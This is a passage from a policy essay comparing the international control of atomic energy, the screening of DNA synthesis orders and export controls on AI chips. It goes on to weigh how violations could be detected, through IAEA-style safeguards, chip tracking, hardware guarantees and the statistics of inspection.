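In early 1946 the American government needed a position on atomic energy for talks at the United Nations. It asked five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the most popular idea, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors into each country's nuclear plants. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

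The consultants rejected relying on inspection alone because making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs involve much of the same work. Inspectors would have to judge what a country intended, and a single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 of them. The consultants also thought that as long as rival nations ran such plants, each would suspect the others and have a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all the dangerous activities itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer reactors and use radioactive materials in medicine and science, under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise and so provide a clear warning, which the consultants called a "red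 light". If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rule, whatever they say the uranium is for.

Uranium suited the plan because it is the only natural material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with the help of uranium. The consultants expected prospectors to find more uranium, but thought rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area to watch.

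The plan also relied partly on a technical safeguard called denaturing. An engineer can denature uranium-235, the form used in bombs, by mixing it with uranium-238. The mixture still works as reactor fuel, but ordinary chemistry can't separate the two because they are chemically identical. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

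Many readers thought denaturing was a complete solution, and in April 1946 the State Department (1946) published a correction by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that denaturing helped but could not provide adequate safety on its own. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a country might already have such plants, it would be unwise to count on even one year's warning.

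Plutonium is harder to denature than uranium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* confirms that the United States successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. That label covered a wide range of mixtures at the time, so the test doesn't settle how well plutonium from a modern power station would perform, but it is reason enough not to rely on denatured plutonium. Dilution still protects uranium. Most power stations use fuel with about 5% uranium-235 or less, which is far too weak for a bomb. But a country with enough centrifuges can enrich that fuel further, so this safeguard depends on controlling centrifuges.

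The plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test it. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it, and Baruch added punishments that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days after Baruch's June 1946 speech by proposing to ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States refused to give up its bombs without controls, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. In December, the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but within weeks the plan had no chance of taking effect.

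Milder terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, which it tested in 1949. Controlling an input does little to stop a state that has its own supply and has decided to go ahead.

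Uranium ore also proved more common than American officials had hoped, and the choke point became the equipment that turns ore into bomb material. Supplier governments have coordinated exports of nuclear technology since the 1970s. This slowed some countries but didn't stop Pakistan, which used centrifuge designs taken from a European company and bought many of the parts from Western firms.

### Who has to screen orders for DNA

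Synthetic DNA is much harder to control than uranium, because thousands of laboratories need it for ordinary research. A biologist sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it. A careful supplier checks the customer's identity and uses software to compare the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If something matches, a specialist reviews the order and asks what it is for. Under British guidance, suppliers should verify a customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). In 2025 researchers reported weaknesses in widely used screening software, and its developers fixed most of them.

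No American law requires a company to screen orders simply because it sells DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that sets rules for buyers instead. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A federal institute will test the screening software. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027.

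It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the buyer doesn't have to order it from a company. Each machine must block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers can skip screening and charge less. This is another example of the safety tax, and the tax may be growing because, as *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) notes, DNA keeps getting cheaper while the labour needed for screening gets more expensive. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would be steps toward one.

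The European Union had no common mandatory screening system in mid-2026, and no binding global standard existed, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026). An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) notes that countries don't have to adopt it. A national mandate on suppliers might send customers abroad. A rule about what grantees may buy avoids this problem because it applies wherever the supplier is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

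The protection that partial screening gives depends on what the buyer knows. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and another of 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers don't screen could order from them and never be caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That seems sensible while gaps remain, although it makes it harder for the public to see which suppliers aren't screening properly.

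### From lithography machines to data centres

AI chips look much more like uranium than like DNA because they are expensive, physical and hard to make. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, whereas a chip can be in only one place. In the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their co-authors argued for using chips to govern AI. They argued that large amounts of computing power are detectable, that regulators can count chips and suppliers can deny them to particular users, and that very few companies make them. Much later work builds on the paper.

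The last of these advantages comes from the supply chain, which is extremely narrow near the start and widens towards the end.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Restrictions affecting China |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial maker | None sold to China |
| Manufacturing | TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips | US rules limit what it can make for Chinese designers |
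| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the US | US controls since December 2024 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with Google, Amazon and AMD | Licence needed above a performance limit |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell, Foxconn and others | Rules for the chips also apply to the servers |
| Data centres | Many companies in many countries | Renting chips abroad was still allowed in May 2026 |

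The machines in the first row print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Chinese manufacturers have these older machines and can draw finer lines with them by exposing a chip several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

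Controls at a choke point restrict new supplies, but everyone keeps the chips they already have. This matters less while supply is growing fast. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. In that case, chips not yet made would provide about nine-tenths of the total by the end of that period. The longer a government waits to impose controls, the more chips there will be that the controls don't cover.

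### What American export rules restrict

In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department, which can refuse it. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad, because factories such as TSMC's depend on American tools and software.

The first version covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was about as powerful as its best chip but had slower connections. In 2023 the department closed this gap with a new measure:

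total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of about 2,400. The H20 runs models better than you would expect from its score because it has fast memory. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue.

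In January 2026 the department went further and agreed to consider licences for chips scoring up to 21,000, which includes the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Its conditions included testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to American sales. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, remained off limits. The policy moved from keeping China well behind to keeping it roughly a generation behind. Companies have had to follow several reversals, which is difficult when chips take years to design and the rules change every few months.

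### Smuggling, and bills to track chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, and each way of estimating the number misses something.

Court cases give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, if the charges are true, because they leave out smugglers who haven't been caught. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, that would be roughly 8,300 servers containing 67,000 chips.

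Journalists can trace the market for restricted chips. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This method finds deals that prosecutors have missed, but it may count the same chips more than once if they appear in several sellers' paperwork.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist extrapolated from such evidence to the whole trade. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to settle much of the argument about whether controls work, because smuggling could be a minor problem or could supply a large part of the computing power for China's frontier training.

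The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would make exporters report chips that end up in the wrong place. One method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip puts the chip at most

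200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* kilometres

away. A reply to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres, and so not in China. A smuggler can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical hurdles to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors. They gave location tracking built into chips their lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning it had no working prototypes. Progress may have been faster than that rating implied, because Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The company opposes compulsory kill switches and backdoors, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security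 risks in its H20 chip, so visible tracking could push some lawful Chinese buyers towards domestic chips.

Tracking also can't show who is using a chip. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law in May 2026 covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad, so this isn't smuggling. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. Enforcing it would require cloud companies to know their customers, including any who rent through a shell company.

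### Did the controls slow China down?

There is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers have fewer chips than they want. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies say a chip shortage is holding them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. These remarks are useful evidence because a company that wants investors has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, although it might do so to win government support.

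Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so its account deserves some caution. It acknowledges that American models were probably only several months ahead when it wrote, a small lead given the large difference in chips. It says the lead is small because Chinese developers rent or smuggle American chips and learn from the outputs of American models.

Critics say the controls led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote how the chips exchange data to work around the slow connections between them. But DeepSeek published its methods, and developers with more chips can use them too. Anthropic adds that finding better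 algorithms takes many experiments, and so a lot of computing power.

The evidence on chipmaking is also mixed. China launched its main semiconductor fund in 2014 and its Made in China 2025 strategy a year later, long before the American controls, so Huawei would have had state support anyway. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips while they could easily get better ones from Nvidia. The controls plausibly gave Huawei customers sooner, though they also denied it the best chipmaking machines.

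Better algorithms mean that a shortage of chips buys time and doesn't keep a capability out of reach for good. Suppose one country has *R* times as much computing power as another for its largest training run, both have the same algorithms, and *g* is again the yearly gain in training efficiency. The second country can match the first one's current model after

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

years, even if it never gets another chip. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If the largest training runs differed by the same factor, *t* would be about 16 months when *g* is 6 and 26 months when *g* is 3. That is close to the 12 to 24 months of lead that Anthropic hopes for. The delay would be shorter if China concentrated its chips on one project or kept acquiring more, and longer if American companies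 kept their best algorithms secret. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that the shorter figure may be nearer the truth.

The controls could have both slowed Chinese developers and pushed them to be more efficient. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare how much computing power, including from chips rented abroad, went into leading Chinese and American models of similar ability. If Chinese developers' efficiency had improved faster than American developers' since 2022, they probably learned something from the shortage. If both had improved at the same rate, Chinese developers were probably following a worldwide trend and would have been further ahead with more chips.

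The reversals in American policy also offer a partial test of whether export controls drive Chinese companies to Huawei. If they do, Huawei's orders should have risen when the H20 became unavailable in April 2025 and fallen once Nvidia could sell better chips again. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, so researchers would have to separate what the companies wanted from what their government allowed. The answer matters for policy because stopping smuggling and offshore rental would widen the American lead if these practices explain why the lead is so small, but would do much less if Chinese developers have learned to manage without the chips.

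## Detecting violations

Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers took to China in 2024 differ by a factor of more than ten. A government that knows so little about who has the chips can't punish many violators, so its rules do less to deter others. Limits therefore need verification, meaning ways for an outsider to check whether others are keeping a rule or agreement.

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience of detecting violations. They have had to decide which materials to look for, how much of a material matters, and how soon they need to notice a loss.

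### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency calls these checks "safeguards", a term that means something different when applied to AI models.

Each country declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras behind between visits. For each plant they work out

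material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − shipments − closing stock.

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A thief could therefore take enough for ten bombs without the loss being distinguishable from measurement error, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras.

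The deadlines depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
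| The same, in compounds such as oxide | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed for conversion. The first row doesn't meet this standard, because a country with its workshops ready could finish the metal parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline.

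A country can take nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. Inspectors rely mainly on frequent visits to catch a sudden theft and on the yearly material balance to catch a slow one. The country can try to hide the theft by falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

### What Iraq left off its declaration

All these checks begin with what a country has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year during the 1980s. They found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in buildings it hadn't declared, some of them at Tuwaitha. Inspectors learned the extent of this only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Iraq had also begun a crash programme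 in 1990 to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, but the war interrupted it.

The IAEA had been checking whether declarations were correct, and now it also had to check whether they were complete. It started a reform programme in 1993 that led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, an agreement each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for dust, since enrichment leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. The IAEA will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but a country can also stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

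### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, who moved to the United States in 1992, said that more than 60,000 people worked on the whole programme in the late 1980s. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came. Some of Alibek's claims are disputed. However, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*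 (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas based on documents and the accounts of other participants, also describes a very large programme, with dozens of institutes, factories and test sites.

Other countries had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. The West got its first detailed inside account of the program in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

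Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over company secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology also made agreement harder, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

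### Why governments turn inspectors away

It seems odd that rivals don't simply agree to more inspections. Both would save money by building fewer weapons, and a country that means to keep its word should be glad to prove it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the refusals with a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches for it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

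[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs *k*, has a chance *λ* of succeeding in any one period, and is worth *G* if it succeeds. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose. *S* is the value of the deal, which ends if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails but the other side detects it, which has probability *τ*.

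With the invented values *λ* = 10%, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the temptation is worth 3. If the other side detects 20% of unsuccessful efforts, the expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. At 50%, the expected loss rises to 5.5 and the deal holds.

More inspection raises *τ*, but it can also make the inspected country less secure. Inspectors who look inside a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. If they learn enough, their government may do better by breaking the deal and using the information. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal has to allow enough openness to reveal cheating without putting the inspected country at risk, and that sometimes no level of openness does both.

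They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War. On their account, Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. Other countries couldn't be sure that his programmes had ended, and that doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside.

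To find which technologies make this problem worst, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. A widely used technology is riskier to open to inspectors because they will also see much that is unrelated to the inspection.

| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
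|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft: agreements, with inspections limited or left to spies |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" |

Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspectors. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart from outside, but inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or its car industry, so governments can tolerate inspections.

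How easy it is to tell military from civilian uses of a technology can change. In 1964 the Americans wanted inspections at Soviet launch sites because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and similar pads. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in underground silos, and the two countries limited them without inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and armed forces and companies will use them for almost everything. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states may then detect a violation only after it has done damage.

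That seems right for finished AI models, which are files, but training is less clear. Daley says frontier computing "sits uneasily between the cases", because thousands of chips with their own power supply and cooling are easy to find, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and how a laboratory does its most valuable work. Vaynman and Volpe left technologies that merely support weapons out of their data, so their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested.

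The missile example suggests that states could make AI easier to verify by changing how they build it. If they trained frontier models only in a few declared data centres used for nothing else, inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets, and large training runs anywhere else would be suspicious.

### Koonin's case that there is nothing to inspect

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that AI can have no equivalent of the IAEA. He ranks dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because enrichment plants and reactors are large and bomb tests shake the ground. Biological weapons are in the middle. A government might notice an order for dangerous DNA, a large animal trial, or a country vaccinating its own people before an attack.

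He puts AI at the hard-to-detect end of the range. Data centres also run advertising and weather forecasts, anyone can buy or rent the chips, and the methods are public. A training run leaves no trace in the air or the ground, whereas scientists detected illegal production of the refrigerant gas CFC-11 from air samples. He writes that "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory". He adds that authoritarian states could secretly ignore an AI treaty that democracies would visibly obey. He also says AI is making biological weapons harder to detect, by helping to design sequences that screening software may not recognise.

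Koonin is persuasive about small models and copying, but he overstates how hard it is to detect frontier training, which needs tens of thousands of chips, far more than anyone has in a bedroom. A cloud company can also see much more of what a customer is doing than a satellite can.

His own alternative has a similar weakness. He would seek narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons with AI, because he thinks they are easier to verify. But a state could do that work on a few servers in an existing laboratory, which would be much harder to find than a frontier training run. Such bans may be easier to agree on, because accepting them wouldn't mean giving up benefits such as new cancer drugs, but that doesn't make them easier to verify.

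### What inspectors could check

The most detailed answer to this kind of pessimism came a year earlier, from researchers mostly at RAND, an American research institute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit themselves to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They split verification into four checks:

1. Developers really did the training and other work they declared.
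2. That work complied with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no large undeclared work on the side.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a large hidden collection of chips spread over many places.

A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so an excellent system for the first three does little good if the fourth is poor. Evaluators working inside a company can help check declared work but may never hear about a secret site, much as the IAEA inspected declared sites in Iraq and missed secret ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

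| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Basic versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Taps on the network | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
| Power and other sensors | The declared work has to account for the electricity the chips used | Needs research and new sensors |
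| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers don't match | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Already in use |

The third layer also needs a way to catch false declarations. Inspectors could pick random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on chips they trust, and see whether they get about the same weights. Someone cheating might be able to fake results that pass this check, a problem researchers haven't fully solved.

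Inspectors looking for hidden chips would start at the factories. A registry could record each advanced chip and its owner, and inspectors would check a random sample from manufacture to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspecting data centres by video and requiring buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which a smuggler who had already sold the chips couldn't do. According to the paper, return requirements and location checks based on signal delay would be new to export control, but existing technology or legal frameworks would be enough for both.

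A registry does little about chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI located the data centres for only 15%, though it searched only for large sites and used public sources. A government with spies and legal powers should be able to locate more, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

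Satellites can help detect data centres by their distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably only above about 10 megawatts, which is the electricity used by roughly 8,000 American homes and enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days and California's threshold of 10^26 in under ten months. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a developer with equally good methods might train a similar model in a building that satellites could miss.

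### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious proposals build the checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, describes a system with two main parts. The first is a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip, reads the data going in and out, and checks it against agreed rules. The second is a secure enclosure that, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering. The processor could report what the chip had done, or it could stop the chip from breaking a rule.

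This could ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a device can report "complies" or "doesn't comply" and keep everything else secret. But it is hard to get rivals to trust such a device. China would worry that an American device had a backdoor, and the US would worry about a Chinese one. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could supply its own processor and that the chip would run only if both agreed. They also want inspectors in the factories and tests on about one in a thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, chance of picking at least one.

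Parts of this exist. Nvidia and other chip designers sell or have announced chips with a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to test a model privately. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. A flaw in a chip's hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and based on Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

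It is uncertain how long the rest would take. Baker and colleagues expect research and pilots first, then attempts by the best security experts to break the designs, then mass production. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start at short notice, but cheats could probably get round the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of their system could grow "relatively quickly", with very high assurance coming later. Neither estimate is precise enough for a negotiator to put dates in a treaty. Daley offers a discouraging precedent, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing the methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban.

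In the meantime, governments would have to rely heavily on people to report violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. But the Soviet programme involved far more people and still ran for well over a decade under the convention before Pasechnik defected. Secret police watched the staff, so their decisions weren't independent, and most of them knew only their own part of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people. With 20 people, the same calculation gives 18%.

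### How many inspections are enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it would risk, rather than from seismology. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

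The arithmetic of inspection can at least show what a government gets for its visits. Suppose inspectors have a list of every building that could hold a secret data centre, and in each round they visit a random 10% of them. One building on the list, always the same one, contains the secret site. The chance of missing it in any round is 0.9, so the chance of finding it within 12 rounds is

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%.

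With monthly rounds, reaching a 72% chance of detection takes a year, and reaching 95% takes 29 rounds, or nearly two and a half years. A 72% chance may still deter a government that would suffer badly if caught, but it may do little to deter one that expects AI to decide who dominates the next century.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the inspectors. The first is that they recognise the site when they see it. If they do so only half the time, the figure for a year drops to 46%. The second is that the building is on the list. No number of visits will find a building that isn't, and the secret buildings in Iraq weren't on the IAEA's list.

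Smaller training runs make detection harder. A run that needs 100,000 chips can happen in only a few places, but one that needs 1,000 could fit in an ordinary warehouse or office block. If inspectors can visit ten buildings a month and the number of possible sites grows from 100 to 1,000, their chance of finding the right one within a year falls from 72% to 11%. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a violation needs, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they know about.

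A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. This gives inspectors more chances to find a site, but each may look like a small, legal data centre, and inspectors would have to show that the sites were working together. Some may be in countries that never signed. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers could still expose such a project, because it probably needs more accomplices.

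If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, states might want to limit research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 ways to check such limits, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations. Theoretical work may need only a few people and very little hardware, so the third and fourth checks on Baker and colleagues' list would reveal little about it.

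More powerful monitoring tools won't necessarily make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves verification can also improve espionage. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because a future system might extract secrets from inspection records that look harmless today. The inspected country then shares less, its rival becomes more doubtful and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. To slow this cycle, he proposes that the two sides test monitoring tools together before negotiating, and that each be able to check what the other's tools have collected.

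How quickly inspectors detect a violation matters as much as how likely they are to detect it. The 10,000 hidden chips from the earlier example could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so monthly inspections might include only one during the run, with a 10% chance of finding the chips. Inspectors who discover late that plutonium is missing may still be able to recover it, but if they find the chips after training has finished, copies of the weights may already be elsewhere.

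## What happens once a capability can be copied

Once copies of a model's weights are in circulation, nobody can be sure of getting them all back. The outcome then depends on how many people have the capability, how soon they got it, and how well everyone else has prepared.

### How a capability spreads

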